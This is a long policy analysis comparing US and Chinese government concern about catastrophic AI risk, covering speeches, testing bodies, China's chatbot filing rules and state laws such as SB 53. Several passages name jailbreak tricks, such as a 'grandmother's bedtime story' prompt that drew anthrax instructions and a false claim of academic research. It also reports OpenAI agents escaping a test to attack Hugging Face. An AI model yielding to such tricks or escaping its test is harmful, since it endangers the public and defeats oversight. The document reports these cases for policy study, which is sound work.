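Early in 2025 a senior figure from each country spoke about AI to a mostly foreign audience in Europe. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke first, at Davos on 21 January. Besides his line about brakes, he warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a likely and serious danger that people ignore. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* points out that top officials rarely apply this label to a specific risk, and that when they applied it to finance, government action tended to follow. But the danger Ding described was disorderly competition, which China also blames on American export controls, and he didn't say what harm it could lead to.

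At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". This was a prepared speech, so it is harder to dismiss than one of Trump's asides, and a vice president worried about catastrophe would have been much less likely to give it. But it made the administration seem less concerned than it was, because the Action Plan published five months later gave CAISI the job of testing whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction.

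Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China in Paris. According to Concordia AI, he called for using AI for good and for cooperation that promotes development while safeguarding security. These remarks were more supportive of safety than Vance's speech, but he mentioned no catastrophe in them.

Premier Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai in July 2025 adds even less. MIRI quotes his sentence about forming a global governance framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. That sentence closely follows the end of the summary of Xi's April speech to the Politburo, where Xi calls for the early formation of such a framework (早日形成具有广泛共识的全球治理框架). Li was repeating Xi's line, so the two statements should count roughly as one.

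Bessent is the most cautious of the senior American officials. After the Shenzhen meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By Bessent's account, Trump accepted a limit on military AI on the same trip on which he promised to block anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

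Bessent's caution also has limits. His demand for human control of weapons may reflect only a fear of accidental war, as may the one in China's arms control white paper. In the same interview, he called American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In September he had said that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China, according to ABC News. Xi also backed open models in Shanghai.

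### How much the contrast is worth

Xi's language is steadier than Trump's, but Chinese speechwriting produces steady language whatever the leader feels. His requests for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025 and July 2026 are nearly identical, so the second adds little evidence that he is worried. In July 2026 he also referred to loss of control, which was new. That reference would be stronger evidence if he had first made it in a published speech to Party officials, who would have to act on it, rather than at an international conference.

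Trump's improvised remarks can reveal more about what he believes than a speech that aides have drafted and checked. He compared AI warnings to a hoax more than once in September 2026, so it was not a slip. If an unworried president is three times as likely to do that as a worried one, a reader who began at 50% should put the chance that Trump is worried at about 25%. If a worried leader is twice as likely as an unworried one to give Xi's Shanghai speech, the same reader should put the chance that Xi is worried at about 67%.

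The leaders' remarks suggest that China is more worried than the US about loss of control. They are much weaker evidence of a difference on misuse, since Xi speaks only of "malicious use" and Trump of "bad elements", and neither mentioned a weapon or a pathogen in these remarks. The figures also describe only two men, and Trump's are a weaker guide to his government's views than Xi's are. Chinese officials have to build policy around Xi's phrases, whereas Bessent's proposal shows that Trump's officials can depart from his.

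## Which government bodies test for these risks, and what powers do they have?

Xi has asked for monitoring and early warning of AI's dangers. Both require testing the models, but no Chinese government body clearly has the job of testing new models for catastrophic risks. Several American bodies test for at least some of these risks, even though the president compares warnings about AI to a hoax. None of those bodies can stop a company from releasing a model, whereas China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public.

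*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 Asia Society analysis, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the US. The people who know most about testing models tend to lack political or regulatory authority, while those with authority mostly can't evaluate the models. Neither government has a single body that combines technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorisation.

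### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI on 3 June 2025, saying that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

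CAISI's new instructions still cover some catastrophic risks, although its name no longer includes "safety". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs CAISI to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are all misuse risks. The list omits models that escape human control, and an official could use the word "demonstrable" to exclude a danger that nobody has yet observed. Lutnick also gave CAISI work unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

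CAISI kept testing models under its new name. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its two older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and testing without safeguards shows what a user could get by breaking them. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities.

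CAISI's position is precarious, though, because its agreements are voluntary and a later secretary could presumably change its name and task by announcement, as Lutnick did. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would write a similar centre into law. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. A group of U.S. House members (2026) described $10 million of this as allocated to CAISI, but the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ is "up to" $10 million, so CAISI could get less. The full $10 million would be about half of one percent of NIST's money, and CAISI examines models that cost billions of dollars to train. Even Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

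The White House has also interfered with CAISI's leadership. In April 2026 it forced out the new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The episode is weak evidence that the White House was not very worried about what new models could do, since badly frightened officials would have been less likely to turn away a specialist over his former employer.

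### What CAISI publishes

CAISI has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. The earlier ones mostly track how Chinese models compete with American ones, which a government would want to know even if it had no fear of catastrophe. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* rated DeepSeek's models behind American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and also criticized their censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found the best Chinese model of November 2025 still behind the American leaders, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the gap at about eight months in April 2026.

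Two later evaluations are more relevant to catastrophic risk. According to NIST, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with cyberattacks without resistance. But it failed to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks that targeted part of the Chrome browser. According to TechInformed, the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average, with the American models' system-level safeguards switched off. An official could see that as good news about America's lead or as a warning about what American models can do without their safeguards.

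In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to reconsider, partly because the reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). The Kimi K3 results appeared a month later, so the halt either had exceptions or didn't last.

Tests of American models are better evidence that the US government worries about misuse, because rivalry with China is less likely to explain them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has examined Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. It then worked with the company on software that detects dangerous nuclear requests. Rivalry is a less likely reason for that work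 than for the tests.

Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has also tested AI systems. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. The GAO works for Congress, so its investigation doesn't show that the White House was worried.

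### The NSA's classified benchmark

Trump's June 2026 order gave the leading role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and both defends and attacks computer networks. Its director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or approval, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

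Companies can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and they may never learn the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the same official sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors.

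Giving this work to a powerful intelligence agency suggests that the White House takes AI-enabled hacking seriously. But the benchmark doesn't cover pathogens or loss of control, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed in August that the testing framework excludes open models, whose release nobody can undo.

Outsiders can't tell how much testing the US government does. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only selected companies would see the details of the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", but he didn't say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top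 official says* (2026) reports that the agency already uses Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, to look for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. Kosiba's request is weak evidence of worry about catastrophic risk, because an agency that wanted better tools for spying would also ask for every model.

In October Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing. They also wanted agencies to test more rigorously for models that escape their sandboxes (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Their request suggests that no agency was known to be doing this well already.

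### CnAISDA and the laboratories behind it

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before safety and uses "research network" instead of "association", which is a better description.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to a few Chinese scientists who began worrying about advanced AI in the late 2010s. After the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of the first foreign institutes, well-connected experts built a Chinese version. They included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Their claim to have the government's support is credible, but the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its address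 and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government, but it doesn't test models. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, which it could want without fearing a catastrophe. Still, CnAISDA's representatives include people who had already warned about such risks, and an indifferent government could have chosen others.

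Some of its members do run tests. The most capable is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds its own models. It runs OpenCompass, a system covering hundreds of benchmarks, and in 2025 it wrote a framework with Concordia AI for managing frontier risks. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes the laboratory as close to an engineering-focused evaluation body. But he found little public evidence that it can legally demand a rival's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. Because the laboratory develops models, it would also be judging competitors.

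The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, once planned to test for something close to loss of control. Its AI safety benchmark, launched in April 2024, listed "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" among its topics. But in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, Jeffrey Ding notes that the update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts. The only benchmark results he found in a later CAICT report were also about hallucination, and all fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10%.

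Hallucination is a real problem for businesses, but a model that doesn't hallucinate could still seek power. CAICT may have run the other tests and kept the results private. Still, the narrowing fits the fairly low priority CAICT gave loss of control in its November 2025 report, and is mild evidence that the ministry wasn't pressing for answers.

Unlike these laboratories, the CAC has power over generative AI services for the public, which must pass through its registration system. It is also close to the top leadership, because Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee and Xi's chief of staff, holds a post on the Party commission above it. But the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, and the CAC's reviews reflect that connection. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the July 2026 conference in Shanghai with Triolo, heard from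 people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with little attention to weapons. Triolo was more hopeful and saw a major change in Chinese thinking since 2025, though most of his evidence came from laboratories and institutes.

| Body | Status | Access to models | Published technical work | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Office within NIST | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Evaluations, many of Chinese models | None |
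| NSA | Intelligence agency | Voluntary, up to 30 days early | None; its benchmark is classified | Labels models but can't block them |
| NNSA | Nuclear weapons agency | Anthropic's models | Shares safeguard methods with developers | None |
| CnAISDA | Network with unclear official status | None of its own | Doesn't test | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory and developer | No known right to demand it | Benchmarks and a risk framework | None |
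| CAICT | Ministry think tank | No known right to demand it | Chiefly hallucination rates | None |
| CAC | Regulator | Through registration | Standards centred on content | Can withhold registration |

### How a warning would reach someone who could act

Suppose an American company finishes a closed model that can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous virus. If the company has an agreement with CAISI, it may send CAISI a version without safeguards, and government biologists may notice the danger. CAISI would then tell the Commerce Department's leaders, who would tell the White House.

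The company could also skip the test, since it is voluntary, and the NSA might not flag the model because its benchmark measures hacking. The news could then be held up inside the Commerce Department. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the department's leaders went months without deciding what to do about the results. Even if the president heard in time, the testing bodies couldn't block the release. Officials would have to persuade the company or apply a law meant for something else, as they did in 2026 by using export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5.

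Now suppose a Chinese company builds the same model. The company registers it with the CAC, which can refuse the application, before offering it to the Chinese public. But a review focused on forbidden content may never reveal what the model knows about viruses. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could probably find out, but it might not get the model until its public release. If the company had published the weights by then, the CAC could shut down the Chinese service but couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

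The United States is weakest at stopping a release after a senior official learns of the danger, while China is weakest at finding the danger and telling a senior official in time. These different weaknesses can leave the two countries about equally exposed. With invented numbers, suppose the chance that testers find the danger and tell a senior official in time is 0.7 in the United States and 0.2 in China, and the chance that the official then stops the release is 0.3 in the United States and 0.9 in China. The overall chance of stopping the model is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the United States and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 in China.

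Beijing could close much of its testing gap by having the CAC require a serious biology test, since companies already submit to its reviews. Washington would need a new power over an industry that has fought regulation, and Trump's order expressly declined to create one. A worried government is more likely to have made the easier fix, so China's gap is somewhat stronger evidence of a lack of concern about misuse. Trump's refusal also suggests a lack of concern, but less strongly, because officials who fear both pathogens and losing the AI race might accept voluntary tests as a compromise.

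### Which institutions are better evidence of worry

On misuse, the American institutions are clearly stronger evidence of government concern. The NNSA has tested whether AI models can help with nuclear weapons under two presidents, and CAISI kept biological and chemical weapons among its priorities when "safety" was dropped from its name. Chinese institutes have run some similar tests, including on dangerous chemicals, but no Chinese agency with comparable authority is known to do so regularly. China's security ministries or army may test models in secret. As with other gaps in public information from China, the lack of any sign of such testing is only weak evidence against it.

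The evidence that either government is worried about loss of control is weak. Neither CAISI's published instructions nor the NSA's benchmark explicitly covers it, and CAICT stopped reporting on the topics closest to it. The most direct Chinese work comes from institutes such as the one Yi Zeng runs under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose research includes catastrophic and even existential risks. State support for that work is slight evidence that China's government is more worried about this risk, but funding research on a danger takes much less conviction than requiring a regulator to look for it.

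## What must AI developers do by law in each country?

Binding rules allow China's internet regulator, the CAC, to keep a chatbot from the Chinese public, while no US federal law requires developers to look for catastrophic risks. China therefore has more binding AI law, but little of it concerns catastrophic risks. The US laws that address those risks are state laws, and the federal government is trying to override state AI laws.

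### How a company gets a chatbot approved in China

The central rule is Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, which China issued in July 2023. It covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most public chatbots and image generators. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The lawyers warned that it kept changing, so some details may be different now. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the national standard that sets out the tests, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Together they give roughly these steps:

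1. The company registers its algorithm with the central CAC. Lawyers regard this as largely a formality.
2. It checks its training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company can't use that source.
3. It builds a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of those risks.
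4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse to answer and at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing everything sensitive.
5. It files a self-assessment with its provincial CAC office, along with the keyword list, the questions and its rules for labelling data.
6. It gives officials test accounts. They try the model themselves, and the company may have to retrain it several times before they are satisfied.

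Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination of algorithm registration and provincial filing "dual filing". Scholars disagree about whether it amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has described it as mere registration, while Sheehan thinks it works like a licence because officials don't accept a filing until they are satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, although a company can't formally fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again.

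The process hasn't kept many products off the market. By August 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models. By 31 October 2026, it had accepted 1,245 services, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration because they run on models the CAC had already accepted.

### What the 31 risks leave out

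None of the standard's 31 risks is catastrophic as worded. Eight concern political and criminal content, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers. The list doesn't include biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or a model that deceives its testers.

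A company could still test for some of these dangers. It might put a question about nerve agents under "promotion of terrorism" or "endangering national security", much as the state-linked institute in Siddiqui and colleagues' sample treated hazardous chemicals as illegal content. But the standard doesn't require this, and the pass mark would be too low even for a company that did it. Suppose a company includes 20 questions about growing anthrax in its bank of 2,000, and its model answers all 20 correctly but gives no other unsafe answers. If the testers use the whole bank, the model scores 99% and passes easily. Averaging makes sense for rude or politically awkward answers, which each do limited harm, but not for weapons, where one good answer to the wrong person could do great harm.

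The tests also don't have to include attempts to trick the model. Discussing the draft in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise pointed out that a model could refuse a direct question but answer it when the user claims to be doing academic research. The CAC may try such tricks in its own unpublished tests, but the industry insiders Bit Wise spoke to all expected those tests to focus on content too.

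The drafters knew about catastrophic risks. The standard grew out of the TC260 document of February 2024, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) reproduces in English. That document warned about deceptive or self-copying models and about chemical and biological weapons. Even in that document, the warning had little force, because it was in chapter 4 and the compulsory assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. TC260 cut the warning from the draft national standard three months later, and the final version's requirements and list of risks don't restore it.

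TC260 published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework that September, and may have thought that warnings about weapons and runaway AI belonged there. But the Framework is voluntary, so companies can ignore it, and TC260 left the warnings out of the document that officials use when deciding on filings. A very worried regulator would probably have kept them in both.

The Interim Measures also don't apply to research and development that the public can't use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test. If a Chinese company had a similar accident with an unreleased model, it wouldn't have violated the filing requirement, which wouldn't have applied yet.

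The Chinese rule that comes closest to addressing loss of control is an ethics rule. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide, describes trial measures, in effect since March 2026, that require organisations to set up ethics committees for their AI work. Some projects, including highly autonomous AI in settings where safety is critical, may also need a review by outside experts. The authorities could use this review to examine a dangerous agent before anyone builds it. The review is better evidence of worry about loss of control than the filing system is, although the description of highly autonomous AI also fits self-driving buses, not just models that might escape.

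China has enforced the rules as written. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China began a national campaign against companies that hadn't made required filings, hadn't labelled AI-generated content or had spread false information. The campaign doesn't show that officials worry about catastrophic risk, because they would have run the same one if they cared only about controlling information.

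China requires companies to test consumer AI products before release, and the US government doesn't. Tse's supporters sometimes present the filing rules as proof that China is ahead. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast on which Tse appeared in 2025, described China's testing requirements for these products as stronger than any American requirement. But a strict testing requirement doesn't necessarily cover dangers such as pathogens.

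### Article 20 and the missing AI law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, and the new Article 20 has been in force since January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics rules, risk prevention and safety supervision. This puts AI risk in a national statute for the first time. But like the Five-Year Plan, Article 20 has high authority and few specifics. According to The Legal 500, it creates no detailed duties for companies and is mainly useful as a legal basis for later rules.

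A comprehensive AI law could be much more specific. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. Academics have written their own versions. One, from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create an AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities.

China still had no national AI statute as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin, though officials had repeatedly promised that year to speed up work on AI legislation. The justice minister did so in March, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, made a similar promise on 31 July, as the technology news site IT之家 reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the commission, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law. On 6 November the legislature passed laws on cross-border corruption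 and Antarctica, but not on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It also amended the Emergency Response Law, though Xinhua's report doesn't connect the change with AI.

Wang gave a few hints about the law's contents. 凤凰AI研究院's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that he promised safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, stronger requirements for developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to lighten the burden on companies. Compulsory incident reports would bring China closer to California's law. Until a draft appears, though, the repeated promises of a law should count as fairly weak evidence that China's government is worried about catastrophe, because a government might want an AI law for many other reasons.

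### What three American states require

California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Biden's order used the same threshold for its reporting duty until Trump revoked the order. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties under SB 53.

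The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes that an AI commits by itself, or loss of control. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* sets out the main duties of large developers:

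- Publish a framework describing how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and keep it up to date.
- Publish a summary of those assessments for each new model, including what part outsiders played in them.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risks from models that the company uses internally.
- Report critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights or a loss of control.

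Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

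Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework, and California can penalize it for breaking that framework. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach, and the state can't use it to block a release. A cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. Still, the legislature defined catastrophic risk carefully, which suggests it believed the danger was real.

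| | China's filing rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of generative AI to the public | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Weapons | Not among the 31 risks | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Not among the 31 risks | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Outside the rules | Large developers must report on the risks |
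| Power over release | The CAC can withhold acceptance | None |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the financial news site The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California usually allows 15 days. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. New York has already opened registration for the companies the law covers.

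Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. Audits would help with the main weakness of SB 53, which is that outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's own account of what it found.

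### Washington's attempt to override the states

In an executive order of December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He suggested arguing that such laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states or conflict with federal rules. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

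An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to block it. A federal law overriding the states would be surer, and the White House asked Congress for one in March 2026. But it would be hard to pass, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

The White House's opposition to state AI laws doesn't by itself show that it dismisses catastrophic risk. *2026全球AI立法大变局* (Liu and Li, 2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills before state legislatures in 2026, and most had nothing to do with engineered pathogens or AI systems escaping human control. A president who took those dangers seriously might still want one national rule instead of dozens of state rules about chatbots and hiring.

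The details make that explanation less convincing. If Trump objected only to having different rules in each state, he would have wanted a federal law with SB 53's requirements. But the March proposals put no federal duty on catastrophic risk in place of the state ones. In the December order, Trump had said that his proposals to Congress should leave certain state laws alone, including those on child safety and on governments' own use of AI. The order left room to exempt other topics, but he didn't add catastrophic risk.

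Suppose worried officials had a 20% chance of proposing an override with no replacement, and unworried officials had a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, which lowers the probability that the White House is worried from 50% to about 29%. This evidence is slightly weaker because officials may have thought the voluntary federal system for reviewing models was enough.

### Does state law count as the US government's?

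The best reason to count state laws as US government action is that the American constitution gives states real power to make law. Looking only at Washington would miss much of what American officials have done about AI, just as looking only at China's legislature would miss the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). State laws also have national effects, because the largest American developers are based in California or do business there, and a company can't easily limit a safety framework to one state. Congress could have overridden California's SB 53 but has so far left it in place.

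The best reason not to count California's law is that the symmetry argument is about the federal government, which negotiates with Beijing, commands the army and controls exports. By signing the law, Governor Newsom showed that Californian officials were worried enough to act. But Trump's government responded to such laws by creating a team of lawyers to fight them, so it would be odd to treat California's law as evidence that the White House is worried.

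The Party appoints China's provincial leaders and can remove them, so a provincial rule that survives usually has at least Beijing's tolerance. A Chinese local rule on catastrophic AI risk would therefore be some evidence of the national leadership's views. California's SB 53 is almost no evidence of the US government's views, because voters elect governors, who often gain prominence by opposing the president.

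State law should count when comparing American and Chinese public officials at all levels, but not when comparing the two national governments. American officials have put worry about catastrophe into binding state law, and China's officials have done much less. The US federal government has not put that worry into binding law, and neither national government requires its developers to test for weapons or loss of control. People who cite SB 53 against China while defending the campaign to override it are mixing the two comparisons.

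### What companies publish

Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, though no law required them to. The companies, including DeepSeek, promised among other things to test their models by attacking them and to be more open about what the models could do. American and other companies, along with China's Zhipu, had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier, and had also promised to publish frameworks for severe risks.

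A year later, at the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese model companies had published such a framework, though that may have changed since. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI followed up their own framework by testing more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, but the laboratory isn't one of the leading companies.

At least one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, publishes some safety results. Its technical papers include tests of how easily users can get around its model's safeguards. According to the China Media Project, these attacks succeeded up to three times as often against DeepSeek's model as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering result, but these tests don't measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon if its safeguards were removed.

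The China Media Project ran informal tests in late 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both gave its researchers instructions for producing anthrax when asked for the recipe as a grandmother's bedtime story, which is an old trick. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after a single such prompt. This wasn't a careful comparison, and the GAO has since got attack plans from four American chatbots. Still, DeepSeek and Alibaba had both helped to draft the national standard, so the results fit the view that a company can know the Chinese rules very well and still fail to prevent this kind of misuse.

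American companies have published more. Anthropic and OpenAI released frameworks for catastrophic risk in 2023, Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. The first of these came before any American law required them, so they are evidence of what the companies feared, or wanted others to think they feared, not of government action. The China Media Project points out that some companies have also retreated from promises they made at summits. SB 53 makes it harder to do this quietly, because large developers must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days when they significantly change a framework.

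Many Chinese developers published no safety framework, which suggests that the CAC had not made frameworks a priority, at least until the end of 2025. The CAC could demand a framework as easily as it could demand a biology test. American developers can ignore a federal official who asks for a framework, so the gap in published frameworks between the two countries' companies is better evidence about the Chinese government's priorities than about the US government's.

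## What did each government do, and give up, as models grew more dangerous in 2026?

In 2026, the US and Chinese governments each had to decide whether to hold back their own country's best AI models, which would mean a sacrifice. The pressure began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos.

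### The order Trump declined and the order he signed

The White House drafted an executive order inviting developers to show powerful new models to the government up to 90 days before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled the signing that day. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

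Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a version with a 30-day limit, without a ceremony. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the shorter period the only substantive change, though BGR points out that the new version also gave the commerce secretary a say.

The longer review would have put little of America's lead at risk. Although ninety days is half of six months, the low end of Sacks's estimate of the lead, a company could have kept training its next model while it waited, or declined the review altogether. Trump's refusal of a measure that risked so little suggests that he wasn't very worried in May. His signature less than two weeks later suggests that some of his officials were worried, and that he was willing to accept part of what they wanted.

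Under the signed order, the NSA's classified test of hacking ability determines which models are "covered", and their developers may give the government access to them for up to 30 days. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the developer and the government are then meant to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model. This is meant to let organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities repair their systems before attackers have the model. The company can then release it more widely whenever it likes, because the order rules out compulsory licensing.

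The order also directs the Treasury to organise a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and calls on prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted hacking. Both measures make sense for a government worried about cyberattacks, but neither restrains AI developers. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

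### Two American models held back

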